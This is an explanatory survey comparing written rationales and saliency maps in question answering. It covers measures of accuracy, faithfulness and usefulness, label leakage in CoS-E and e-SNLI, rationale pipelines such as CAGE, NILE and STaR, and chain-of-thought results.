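# Written rationales and saliency maps in question answering: accuracy, faithfulness and usefulness

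## What is being compared and on which measures

A question-answering model takes a question, often with a passage or a list of choices, and returns an answer. Most such models today are neural networks with billions of learned weights, and reading the weights does not reveal why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore attach explanations to individual answers. A rationale is a free-text explanation of the answer, written by a model or a person. A saliency method, also called an attribution method, scores each part of the input by its influence on the model's output, and these scores form a saliency map.

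A claim that written rationales are better than saliency maps, or the reverse, may refer to how many questions the system answers correctly (accuracy), how well the explanation reflects what the model did (faithfulness), or how much the explanation helps the reader (usefulness). An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### One question, three explanations

For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Rajani, McCann and colleagues collected human explanations for multiple-choice questions that need everyday knowledge. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices *have fun* (correct), *tasty* and *indigestion*. The rationale below comes from their data, but the highlight and the scores are invented for illustration.

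| Form | Explanation of the answer *have fun* |
|---|---|
| Rationale | "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." |
| Highlight (illustrative) | While eating a **hamburger with friends**, what are people trying to do? |
| Saliency map (illustrative) | friends 0.41, hamburger 0.19, eating 0.12, with 0.08, trying 0.06, every other word 0.02 |

A written rationale can include information that is not in the question. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) describe free text as unconstrained by the words of the input, which suits it to questions whose reasons lie outside the input. In the hamburger example, the rationale's phrase "a good time" is not in the question. It adds knowledge about why people eat together, which links "friends" to the answer *have fun*.

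A highlight is a set of words or sentences marked in the input as the reason for the answer, so it can contain only text from the input. A saliency map also marks the input, but it scores each part by degree. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, define attribution as assigning each input word a relevance score for the model's prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the explanation as a list of real numbers, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads. The scores are specific to one output, so the maps for *have fun* and *indigestion* can differ even though the question is the same. Keeping only the two highest-scoring words in the map above gives a highlight of "friends" and "hamburger".

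Real annotations are less tidy than the hamburger example. Salesforce's *Commonsense Explanations (CoS-E) Dataset* pairs each question with a highlighted span and a free-text explanation. One question, in a copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, is about where one could hear a viola among many other instruments. The answer is *symphony*, and the annotator's rationale is "a viola is a musical instrument that is part of the symphony." A model that receives this sentence can choose *symphony* by matching the word, without reasoning about violas. This is label leakage, in which the rationale helps prediction by naming the answer rather than by giving reasons. The hamburger rationale is a borderline case, because "a good time" comes close to paraphrasing *have fun*.

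### Whether the answer or the explanation comes first

Write x for the input, y for the answer and e for the explanation. In an explain-then-predict system, the model writes a rationale from the question and then produces the answer from the question and the rationale together:

p(e, y | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, has the same form, with one model doing both steps. A predict-then-explain system works the other way round. It settles on *have fun* and then writes a sentence in support:

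p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

Many papers call an explanation produced after the answer a post-hoc explanation. A system can also learn to answer and explain in one network, which Sun writes as p(y, e | x). The formula doesn't specify whether the answer y or the explanation e comes first, but a language model generates text one token at a time, so it must produce one before the other.

As algebra, the two factorisations are interchangeable, because any joint distribution splits either way. What matters is which factors the system actually computes. To get the probability of an answer, sum over every explanation that the system might write. For predict-then-explain this gives

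Σₑ p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) = p(y | x),

because the probabilities of all possible explanations add up to one. The explanation drops out. For explain-then-predict the sum is

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e),

and nothing cancels. A rationale about good company can push the system towards *have fun*, and one about greasy food can push it towards *indigestion*.

A rationale generated before the answer can influence that answer, but it need not. The answering step still receives the original question and may make little use of the rationale, in which case p(y | x, e), the probability of answer y given question x and rationale e, hardly changes with e. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue more generally that when a model's design supposedly guarantees faithful explanations, the guarantee is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is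 attention, a set of internal weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each token. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that use.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and usefulness

Accuracy is the share of questions the answering system gets right. Measuring it requires only reference answers, so it also applies to systems that show no explanations.

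Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The hamburger question shows that an explanation can have either property without the other. Only *have fun* completes "trying to" grammatically, since *tasty* is an adjective and *indigestion* a noun, so a model could choose correctly from grammar alone, without using the hamburger or the friends. If it then printed the sentence about a good time as its rationale, the rationale would be convincing but unfaithful. A faithful saliency map for the same model would highlight "trying to", and most readers would think the map was faulty.

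Shortcuts of this sort are plausible. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) lists discovering such artefacts as one of the main reasons for explaining models. In natural language inference, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, yet models do decently on some of the standard datasets after reading only the second sentence.

If a map gives high scores to words like "the", either the model relies on them or the map misrepresents a model that does not, as Lyu and colleagues point out. Asking people which map looks right cannot settle this, because they do not know what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgements of explanation quality from faithfulness tests. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because a method should explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Similarly,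 the human annotations in CoS-E record why people think *have fun* is right, so resembling them shows only that a model's explanation is plausible.

Written rationales are especially at risk of being plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component learns from human-written examples to produce text justifying the model's decisions. It is trained to sound like a person, and nothing in the training ties the text to the decision. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Saliency methods can also be unfaithful. Any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude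 that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, assessed for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. General claims such as "saliency is faithful" or "rationales are unfaithful" are therefore too coarse to be very useful.

An explanation is useful if it helps the reader do something, such as spot a wrong answer or predict what the model will do next. Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue that this kind of help is not evidence of faithfulness. In it, a system displays a heat map over the input, marking random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users trust the maps that look sensible, distrust the others, and make better decisions, even though the marked words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and whether the answer is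 right will produce some of the same benefit.

The reverse failure occurs in practice. Sun tested token-level saliency as an indicator of how a model uses its context, and found that highly faithful explanations were not necessarily effective indicators.

One common way to measure usefulness is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation predicts the model's answers to altered or follow-up inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, use it to put saliency and rationales on one scale. A predictor P sees the original input x, the model's answer y and a follow-up input x′, and guesses the model's answer to x′. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it:

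ŷ′₁ = P(x, y, x′)  and  ŷ′₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

An explanation's score is how much it increases a predictor's agreement with the model's real answer. Hong and Roth had to turn the saliency scores into sentences first, so their comparison also tests the wording of those sentences. Their main predictor was a language model, GPT-5-mini, so a gain shows that the explanation helped a language model. A separate study is needed to find out whether people benefit equally.

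Lyu and colleagues count this same measurement as a test of faithfulness, reasoning that an explanation true to the model should make the model easier to predict. They acknowledge, however, that a leaked label also makes the model easier to predict. A rationale that helps the observer solve the question may do the same, because the model usually solves it too, so it is safer to treat the measurement as a test of usefulness.

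### Why the accuracy comparison is lopsided

A saliency method explains an answer that the model has already chosen. In the notation above, the map for *have fun* corresponds to e in predict-then-explain, and it drops out of the answer's probability in the same way. By construction, it has no effect on accuracy, however good the map is. A rationale written before the answer can affect accuracy because it is part of the input to the answering step. Reporting that such rationales "improve accuracy compared with saliency" therefore compares a change to the system with a measurement of that system.

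The comparison becomes meaningful once someone feeds saliency back into the model. They could mark the high-scoring words and run the model again, train the model to rely on those words, or use them to guide how a rationale is written, as Sun does in two systems. Rajani and colleagues tried something similar to the first method by giving an answering model the human highlights as extra input, but these are not the model's own saliency.

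Highlights and written rationales differ in content as well as form. A highlight such as "hamburger with friends" repeats words that the model already has, so it can help only by directing the model's use of them. A rationale may add a missing fact, or it may leak the answer. If the rationale improves accuracy more, the reason could be the added knowledge, the leak or the step-by-step form, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them. A fair experiment would run the same model on the question alone, on the question with a highlight and on the question with a rationale, and would check the rationales for leakage.

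An explanation that comes after the answer can affect the answer only through training. Training a model to produce explanations changes its weights, and with them p(y | x), even if the finished system answers first. In *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, Lyu (2024) fine-tuned models on explanations to make the models less reliant on irrelevant cues in the data. Lyu calls this "utility", a term that covers value to developers as well as help to a reader. Lyu and colleagues cite some studies in which more interpretable models lost accuracy and others in which explanations raised it, particularly when training data were scarce.

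### Papers that mean something else by "rationale"

In much of the literature, a rationale is a list of input words. Wiegreffe and Marasović trace this usage to the term "extractive rationales", meaning short and coherent subsets of the input that suffice for the prediction. They prefer the word "highlight", following Jacovi and Goldberg's later argument that "rationale" wrongly suggests human-like intent. Papers on fact-checking often call the same thing "evidence".

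This changes what a result shows. If a paper reports that rationales beat saliency, and its rationales are words picked out by a trained selector, the experiment compared two ways of choosing input words. It didn't test free-text rationales, so the result gives no reason to expect that a sentence about a good time would help a person or a model with the hamburger question.

"Saliency" is also used loosely. Some authors reserve it for methods that work backwards through the network from the output, but Lyu and colleagues observe that the word describes only the form of the result, importance scores for input features, which many different procedures can produce. In a word-list self-explanation, someone asks a language model which input words mattered and it replies with, say, "friends, hamburger". The reply looks like the highest-scoring words in a saliency map, but the model generated it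 as text, as it would a rationale, and nobody measured the influence of either word.

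## Training a model to write a rationale and answer from it

A typical language model of 2018 could not explain an answer on request, so researchers paid people to explain the correct answers to thousands of questions and trained a model to write similar rationales. In many systems, a second model then used the generated rationale to choose the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting has since largely replaced these pipelines, and current models score far higher than the figures below. The older systems are still informative because the rationale writer and the answering model are separate, so an experimenter can remove or swap the rationale and measure the effect on accuracy.

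### CAGE

Rajani and colleagues built CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations) in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* and trained it on their CoS-E data. The questions in CoS-E come from an existing test, CommonsenseQA. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, received each question with its choices and the correct answer, and had to explain why that answer was the most appropriate. They highlighted the words in the question that justified it, then wrote a short rationale based on those words. The web form blocked rationales that had fewer than four words or only copied the question or a choice. The researchers also discarded formulaic rationales, such as those saying that the answer is the only correct option, and collected replacements. Each question has a rationale from one worker. The first release covers 7,610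 training questions and 950 development questions (held out for comparing models), with three choices each.

The rationale writer in CAGE is GPT, an early OpenAI language model. Its prompt consists of the question, the choices and the words "commonsense says". For the hamburger question, training pushes the model to continue with the worker's sentence about a good time. Write C for the prompt, e₁, e₂, … for the tokens of the human rationale, Θ for the model's weights and k for the number of preceding tokens the model can use. Training maximises

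Σᵢ log P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋ₖ, …, eᵢ₋₁, C; Θ),

so the model learns to predict each token of the rationale from the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt does not include the correct answer, which means that GPT can also write rationales for new questions. Nothing in this objective rewards a rationale for leading to the right answer. It rewards only resemblance to what the worker wrote.

The answering model is BERT, a Google network that converts a whole text into vectors. For each choice, CAGE joins the question, the rationale and that choice into one sequence, with separator markers between them. BERT scores each sequence, and the choice with the highest score is the answer. The three sequences for the hamburger question differ only in the choice at the end.

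BERT alone answered 63.8% of the development questions correctly. It reached 65.5% with human rationales during training but not evaluation, and 72.6% with GPT's rationales during both. On 950 questions, the first gain over BERT alone is about 16 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. The second is about 84, which is much less likely to be chance.

BERT was also using the rationales. When Rajani and colleagues replaced the rationales for 50 questions with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% they report for the baseline.

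The test results are less impressive. On the three-choice test set, CAGE scored 64.7%, and BERT given human rationales only during training scored 60.2%. The paper's headline gain of 10 points is over the best earlier result, 54.8% from a fine-tuned GPT. The paper reports no test score for BERT without rationales, so part of that gain may come from using BERT.

CommonsenseQA's organisers then released a harder version with five choices per question, and there the gain from generated rationales disappeared:

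| Five-choice test set | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.7 |
| BERT with human rationales in training only | 58.2 |
| CAGE | 55.7 |

Rajani and colleagues found nothing obviously wrong with the generated rationales. In many of the failures, the rationale contained the correct answer but BERT chose another. For example, the rationale for a question about where to keep spare linens was "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT did not choose *dresser drawers*. They suspect that joining the rationale to the question is not enough to direct BERT to the relevant part. When they used the rationale writer on two other datasets without retraining it, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on one and from 89.8% to 89.5% on the other.

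### Label leakage

Rajani and colleagues gave BERT the human explanations during both training and evaluation to estimate how much a perfect rationale writer could help. They call this an oracle setting because the people who wrote the explanations knew the answers. The experiment is also a rare direct comparison of highlights and rationales as input to the same model on the same questions.

| Input to BERT | Development accuracy (%) |
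|---|---|
| Question | 63.8 |
| Human highlight, without the question | 53.0 |
| Question and human highlight | 70.0 |
| Human rationale, without the question | 84.5 |
| Question and human rationale | 89.8 |
| Question and human rationale, using only rationales that share no word with any choice | 67.6 |

Adding rationales to the question raises accuracy by 26 points, compared with about 6 for highlights. Rajani and colleagues conclude that rationales supply a good deal of information beyond pointing to the useful words in the question. However, much of the 26-point gain could be label leakage, since 58% of the CoS-E rationales contain the correct answer and BERT reaches 84.5% accuracy from the rationale without the question.

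The last row of the table is the best available check. Only 23% of the rationales share no word with any choice, and with these the gain over the question alone shrinks to about 4 points, less than the gain from highlights. But the restriction also leaves much less explanatory text to learn from, and the remaining rationales may belong to unusual questions, so the smaller gain doesn't show that highlights carry more information. Still, the comparison between 70.0% and 89.8% cannot show that written reasons are more useful than highlighted words, because a worker who knows the answer can write it into a rationale but can highlight it only if it appears in the question.

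Counting shared words misses paraphrases such as "a good time" for *have fun*. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead count a rationale as leaking if a trained model can recover the answer from the rationale alone. They use this to correct a measure of how well rationales help an observer predict a model's output. By their estimate, about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E leak. This broader definition also includes good rationales, because a sound argument often gives enough information to infer the answer, and Hase and colleagues say that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad.

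GPT learned to leak answers too. For a question about what feeling knitting gives, with *relaxation* among the choices, it wrote "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing". This closely resembles the formula that the researchers had tried to remove from the human data.

### A loss of accuracy on e-SNLI

A year before CAGE, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) had found that the explain-then-predict order lowered accuracy on natural language inference. Each item in this task pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may follow from it, and the label is entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). The researchers collected rationales for the roughly 570,000 pairs in SNLI, a standard dataset, from annotators who again knew the correct label. Annotators highlighted the important words, then wrote a sentence using at least half of them and some connecting words of their own.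 For a premise in which an adult holds a stick and a hypothesis in which the adult walks away empty-handed, one annotator wrote "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

The researchers started from a recurrent network that encodes the two sentences and classifies the pair. It scored 84.01% on the test set, averaged over five training runs. A predict-then-explain version, trained to write a rationale after choosing the label, scored 83.96%, so writing rationales had almost no effect on accuracy. In the explain-then-predict version, one network wrote a rationale and a second chose the label from the rationale alone. This version scored 81.59%, or 81.71% when the first network used attention over the two sentences. The drop of a little over two points is several times the variation between runs.

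Most of the errors must come from the rationale writer, because the label network scored 96.83% when it received human rationales. That score is high partly because Camburu and colleagues had asked for self-contained explanations, preferring "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". They note that a rationale does not always determine the label. For example, "A woman is a person" can support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the pair.

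The explain-then-predict systems were less accurate but wrote better rationales. Camburu and colleagues graded rationales for the first 100 test pairs, counting only pairs with a correct label. About 64% were correct in the best explain-then-predict system, compared with 35% in the predict-then-explain system, which had been tuned only for label accuracy. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives another reason to write the rationale first. In the predict-then-explain design, the part that writes the rationale cannot access the classifier's workings, so the rationale may not describe the decision. Camburu also warns that a "correct" rationale here is a valid argument for the right label, not necessarily a faithful account of how the model chose it.

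Two differences could explain why rationales helped CAGE on three-choice questions but hurt the e-SNLI model. First, BERT received the question along with GPT's rationale, whereas the e-SNLI label network received only the rationale. Second, CommonsenseQA depends on knowledge that the question doesn't contain, which GPT could supply from its pretraining (its earlier training on large amounts of text), while in natural language inference most of the relevant information is already in the two sentences. Neither difference explains why CAGE failed on five choices.

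### Learning what to write from the answer alone

Human rationales are expensive to collect. Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, did without them. Their generator reads a question q and writes a few words c, which they call a hypothesis, and a classifier uses those words to choose an answer. Training maximises the expected log-probability of the correct answer a*:

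E[log p(a* | q, c)], with c drawn from the generator.

The generator thus learns to write whatever helps the classifier.

The difficulty is that neural networks learn by making small changes to their weights in the direction that improves the objective, and a choice of word doesn't change smoothly. Either the generator writes "closet" or it writes "drawer". Latcinnik and Berant use the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator to get round this. Suppose the generator gives word w probability π_w. The method adds random noise g_w from a particular distribution, the Gumbel, to log π_w. Choosing the word with the highest total is equivalent to drawing a word with probabilities π. The method also computes a smooth version of the choice,

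y_w = exp((log π_w + g_w)/τ) / Σᵥ exp((log π_v + g_v)/τ),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the temperature τ controls how closely y approaches a single choice. On the forward pass the classifier receives the actual word. On the backward pass, when the system works out how to adjust its weights, it behaves as if the classifier had received the smooth mixture y. The adjustment is only approximate, but it reaches the generator.

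A second problem is that a strong classifier does not need the hypothesis. If both models start from the same pretrained weights, the classifier already has any knowledge the generator could add. Latcinnik and Berant showed this on five-choice CommonsenseQA. With a strong classifier alone, the generated words were meaningless, and accuracy on the development set was 70.0% both with the hypothesis and with it blanked out.

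Their remedy was a deliberately weak classifier that never receives the question. It represents each word as a vector and scores an answer by the average similarity between the hypothesis words and the answer words:

sᵢ = (1 / (|c| |aᵢ|)) Σⱼ Σₖ c⃗ⱼ · a⃗ᵢₖ

Here c⃗ⱼ is the vector for the j-th word of the hypothesis, a⃗ᵢₖ is the vector for the k-th word of answer i, and |c| and |aᵢ| are the numbers of words. This classifier can succeed only if the generator writes something relevant. On its own it reached at most 58.0%, so the researchers trained it jointly with the strong classifier, both reading the same hypothesis. The best joint system scored 70.9%, against 71.0% for a conventional model that goes straight from question to answer. Blanking out the hypothesis now lowered accuracy to 60.7%, so the strong classifier had come to depend on it. The drop doesn't show that the hypothesis added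 knowledge, because the conventional model does just as well without one.

The output is closer to a list of words than a rationale. When asked where someone might store an unused chess set, the best joint system produced "cupboard drawer cabinet closet basement"; the correct answer was *cupboard*. The weak classifier rewards similarity to the answer, so leakage is inherent in this design. The lists are still useful for diagnosing errors. For a question about where you would use a folding chair but *not* store one, the system produced "cupboard cabinet closet drawer room", which suggests that it failed to account for the negation.

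### One rationale for each possible answer

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) objects that explain-then-predict systems often only appear to explain first. To write a rationale for the correct label, the first model must already have selected a label. Human rationales for entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs also tend to follow different templates, so the second model can predict the label from the style of the rationale, whatever its content. CAGE offers some support for this objection. Rajani and colleagues also trained a version of GPT that wrote its rationale after being given an answer, and its output was often identical to the ordinary version's, or differed only in word order or in which choice it named.

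For NILE, which works on e-SNLI, Kumar and Talukdar trained three copies of the language model GPT-2, each on the human rationales for one label. For every pair of sentences, one copy writes a rationale for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral, so none of them has to choose a label. Another pretrained model, RoBERTa, then scores the rationales, and the one with the best score determines the label. In the simplest version, RoBERTa scores each rationale separately, using only the two sentences and that rationale. The choice of label then has to depend on the rationales, because all three labels would otherwise get the same score.

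RoBERTa can still use the rationales in the wrong way. It might recognise from a rationale's style that it argues for entailment, then decide from the two sentences alone whether entailment holds, ignoring the argument. Kumar and Talukdar tested for this by replacing each rationale with a random one of the same type, taken from another pair. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the model was relying mainly on style. They then added training examples in which the model had to score the genuine rationale above random ones of the same type. After that, the swap reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, roughly what guessing among three labels would give.

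| System | SNLI test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Label predicted from the two sentences, rationale chosen afterwards | 91.49 |
| NILE with the extra training examples (two versions) | 90.73 and 90.91 |
| Label predicted from three rationales only (three versions) | 84.13 to 88.11 |
| Explain-then-predict from one rationale, rebuilt with the same pretrained models | 86.22 |

NILE's accuracy is thus less than a point below that of an ordinary classifier, and well above that of the older explain-then-predict design. The gap was larger on pairs from MultiNLI, a dataset the systems had not trained on, where the ordinary classifier scored 79.3% and NILE about 73%. NILE's design produces a rationale that demonstrably affects the answer, but it did not improve accuracy over the ordinary classifier in any of these experiments.

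### QUARTET

The clearest gain in this period came from QUARTET, a system that doesn't write free text. Rajagopal, Tandon and colleagues (2020) presented it in *What-if I ask you to explain*, which covers questions about processes, such as how a change in the price of coal affects electricity generation. The model receives a paragraph describing the process, a change and a possible effect, and must decide whether the effect increases, decreases or stays the same. It also produces a highlight as its explanation, made of up to two sentences from the paragraph, each with a direction. If coal becomes expensive, for example, it outputs a chain in which less coal burns, less heat comes from coal and less electricity results.

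QUARTET makes four predictions from one shared BERT network: the first sentence, the second sentence, the direction of the change in those sentences, and the answer. Training minimises the sum of the four errors. QUARTET scored 82.07% on the WIQA benchmark, against 75.19% for a BERT model that predicted only the answer. Accuracy improved most, from 53.6% to 65.7%, on questions where the paragraph does not mention the change and the model must use common sense to connect the two.

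QUARTET predicts the answer with a separate output layer and does not compute it from the sentences it chooses as an explanation, although Rajagopal and colleagues describe the answer as derived from the explanation. A few consistency rules link the answer to those sentences. The gain therefore looks like an effect of training, in which learning to find the relevant sentences improves the representation that the model also uses to predict the answer. This is uncertain, because QUARTET also combines several internal layers of BERT in a way that the baseline does not. The result is good evidence that supervision from explanations can raise accuracy, but it provides little evidence about free-text rationales.

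### Choices for someone building such a system

Anyone building a pipeline has to decide where the answering model's rationales come from, both in training and in use. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) provides the most useful figures, because it uses the same pretrained model, Google's T5-Base, in every role. The fourth row of the table below is derived from the differences it reports between accuracy with and without a rationale.

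| What the model receives or does | CoS-E, three choices (%) | CoS-E, five choices (%) | e-SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the question | 69.16 | 61.75 | 90.95 |
| Answers from the question, then writes a rationale | 64.84 | 55.61 | 90.81 |
| Answers from a generated rationale alone | 53.47 | 45.45 | 89.11 |
| Answers from the question and a generated rationale | 57.05 | 48.98 | 89.32 |
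| Answers from a human rationale alone | 84.84 | 68.63 | 97.67 |
| Answers from the question and a human rationale | 90.42 | 80.84 | 98.72 |

(For e-SNLI, "the question" means the two sentences.)

Adding a generated rationale to a three-choice question lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with the question alone, probably because the answering model had been trained on a different kind of rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained it on human rationales, which nearly always support the correct answer, so it learned to rely on them. A generated rationale supports whichever answer the model that wrote it favoured, and when that answer is wrong, the answering model repeats the mistake. CAGE avoided most of this mismatch by training BERT on GPT's rationales. But GPT wrote those rationales for questions it had been trained on, so they may have been better than the ones BERT received later.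 Training the rationale writer on only part of the data, then training the answering model on the rationales it generates for the rest, would remove this difference.

Hase and colleagues note that about a fifth of the human-written rationales in the second release of CoS-E come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to their questions. These duplicates may have contributed to CAGE's poor result on five-choice questions, and they make any negative result on that release harder to interpret.

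Hiding the question from the answering model guarantees that all the information it gets about the question comes through the rationale, but this can greatly reduce accuracy. Someone who has only the hamburger rationale and three choices is solving a different problem from the original one. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, even with human rationales, hiding the question lowered accuracy by about 6 points on three-choice CoS-E and 12 points on five-choice. The drop was only 1 point on e-SNLI, where annotators had written self-contained explanations. For commonsense questions, it is therefore better to keep the question and test separately whether the rationale influences the answer. Latcinnik and Berant, and Kumar and Talukdar, did this by blanking out or swapping the rationale.

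A rationale can add less when the answering model is stronger. Hase and colleagues rebuilt CAGE's design with two T5 models and also tested three other ways of combining answers and rationales. None of the four changed accuracy significantly. The largest change on three-choice CommonsenseQA was a drop of 2.1 points, well within chance. This suggests another explanation for CAGE's original gain. GPT and BERT were pretrained differently, and a rationale that leans towards one answer passes GPT's prediction to BERT. Part of the gain may therefore be what simply combining the two models' predictions would produce. None of these papers tested this, though the comparison would take little compute.

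Claims about rationales most often go wrong in the choice of baseline. *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier and a rationale writer together and reports 87.0% on three-choice CoS-E and 80.8% on five-choice. Its main results table compares these with 63.8% and 56.7% for BERT. But the classifier is ALBERT-xxlarge, a much stronger pretrained model, and the table has no row for ALBERT-xxlarge trained without explanations. The five-choice BERT figure is also a test result from Rajani and colleagues, while Li and colleagues evaluated on the development set. The choice of model can change accuracy a lot. In the same table, two sizes of T5, both trained to answer and explain, score 59.4% and 82.7% on five choices.

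A fair baseline is the same pretrained model, trained on the same questions without rationales, tuned just as thoroughly, and evaluated on the same set. A pipeline of two T5-Base models has 440 million parameters, twice the 220 million of a single model, so it should also be compared with a baseline of equal size, in which two models answer the question independently and combine their scores.

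## Step-by-step reasoning in large language models and answer accuracy

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the same large language model generates both the rationale and the answer. This removes the mismatch between human and generated rationales that hurt the T5 pipelines. But experimenters cannot simply disconnect the rationale generator, so the rationale's effect on accuracy is harder to measure.

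### Prompting, self-training and reinforcement learning

The first method needed no training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed a few solved examples in front of each question. An ordinary prompt of this kind shows questions with answers. Theirs added a rationale between the two, and the model imitated the format. In one of their CommonsenseQA examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are. The rationale begins "The answer must be a place with a lot of people", rules out the race track, desert, apartment and roadblock, and settles on *populated areas*. (A later method, AMPLIFY, builds the example rationales from saliency scores.)

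On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, these prompts raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. On CommonsenseQA, PaLM rose only from 78.1% to 79.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% and its Codex from 82.3% to 77.9%. Small models wrote fluent but illogical rationales and often answered less accurately with them than without them.

Prompting leaves the model's weights as they were. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on its own successful rationales, in a loop:

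1. Prompt the model with about ten example rationales, and have it write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the rationales that led to the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for a rationale again. If the model now reaches that answer, keep the rationale but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then repeat with the new model.

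Steps 1 and 2 approximate a standard objective from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. With x for the question, y for the correct answer, and ê and ŷ for the rationale and answer that the model samples, the objective is the expected number of correct answers,

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

and its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(êᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)].

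The indicator 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so rationales that end in a wrong answer contribute nothing. The update makes whole successful samples more likely, so no gradient has to pass through the choice of a word, a problem Latcinnik and Berant handled with the Gumbel-softmax.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Fine-tuned to answer CommonsenseQA directly, it scored 60.0% on the development set. STaR reached 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them. Unlike most of the earlier pipelines, STaR was compared with a baseline that used the same pretrained model and had the same questions available. The 12.5-point gain on 1,221 questions is far too large to be due to chance, though reporting the best result on the development set probably overstates STaR's accuracy a little. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 5.8% with direct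 fine-tuning to 10.7% with STaR.

STaR's filter checks only the answer. On a five-choice question, a worthless rationale still passes about one time in five.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, was trained without human-written reasoning. Its developers used simple rules to reward correct final answers and the required output format. The resulting text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers therefore started the full model on thousands of readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on selected outputs, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also targeted helpfulness and harmlessness. In the reasoning stages, good arguments are rewarded mainly for leading to correct answers.

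### What the early evidence showed by type of question

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested whether the gains in arithmetic carried over to questions about a text. They used 250 test items from each of three datasets. The first is synthetic, and each item lists facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then asks a question that needs two of them. The second is a version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs added. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The third is e-SNLI. The table gives the average accuracy of two of their four models over several sets of prompt examples.

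| Model and position of the rationale | Synthetic (%) | HotpotQA (%) | e-SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no rationale | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| InstructGPT, before the answer | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| InstructGPT, after the answer | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002, no rationale | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| text-davinci-002, before the answer | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| text-davinci-002, after the answer | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

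InstructGPT gained 4 to 5 points on the two question-answering sets, which is not much more than the variation between prompts, and lost 15 points on e-SNLI. Two older models, OPT and GPT-3, gained on HotpotQA but lost on the other two sets. Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three, and OpenAI had not published how it differed from the others.

The rationales were often wrong. On the synthetic questions, 72.8% of those that InstructGPT wrote before answering matched the facts given, and 64.8% supported the answer that followed. False rationales tended to accompany wrong answers. On HotpotQA, when the rationale came first, a true rationale accompanied a correct answer, or a false rationale a wrong one, 80% of the time. Ye and Durrett raised accuracy on all three datasets by using automatic estimates of a rationale's reliability to adjust the model's predictions.

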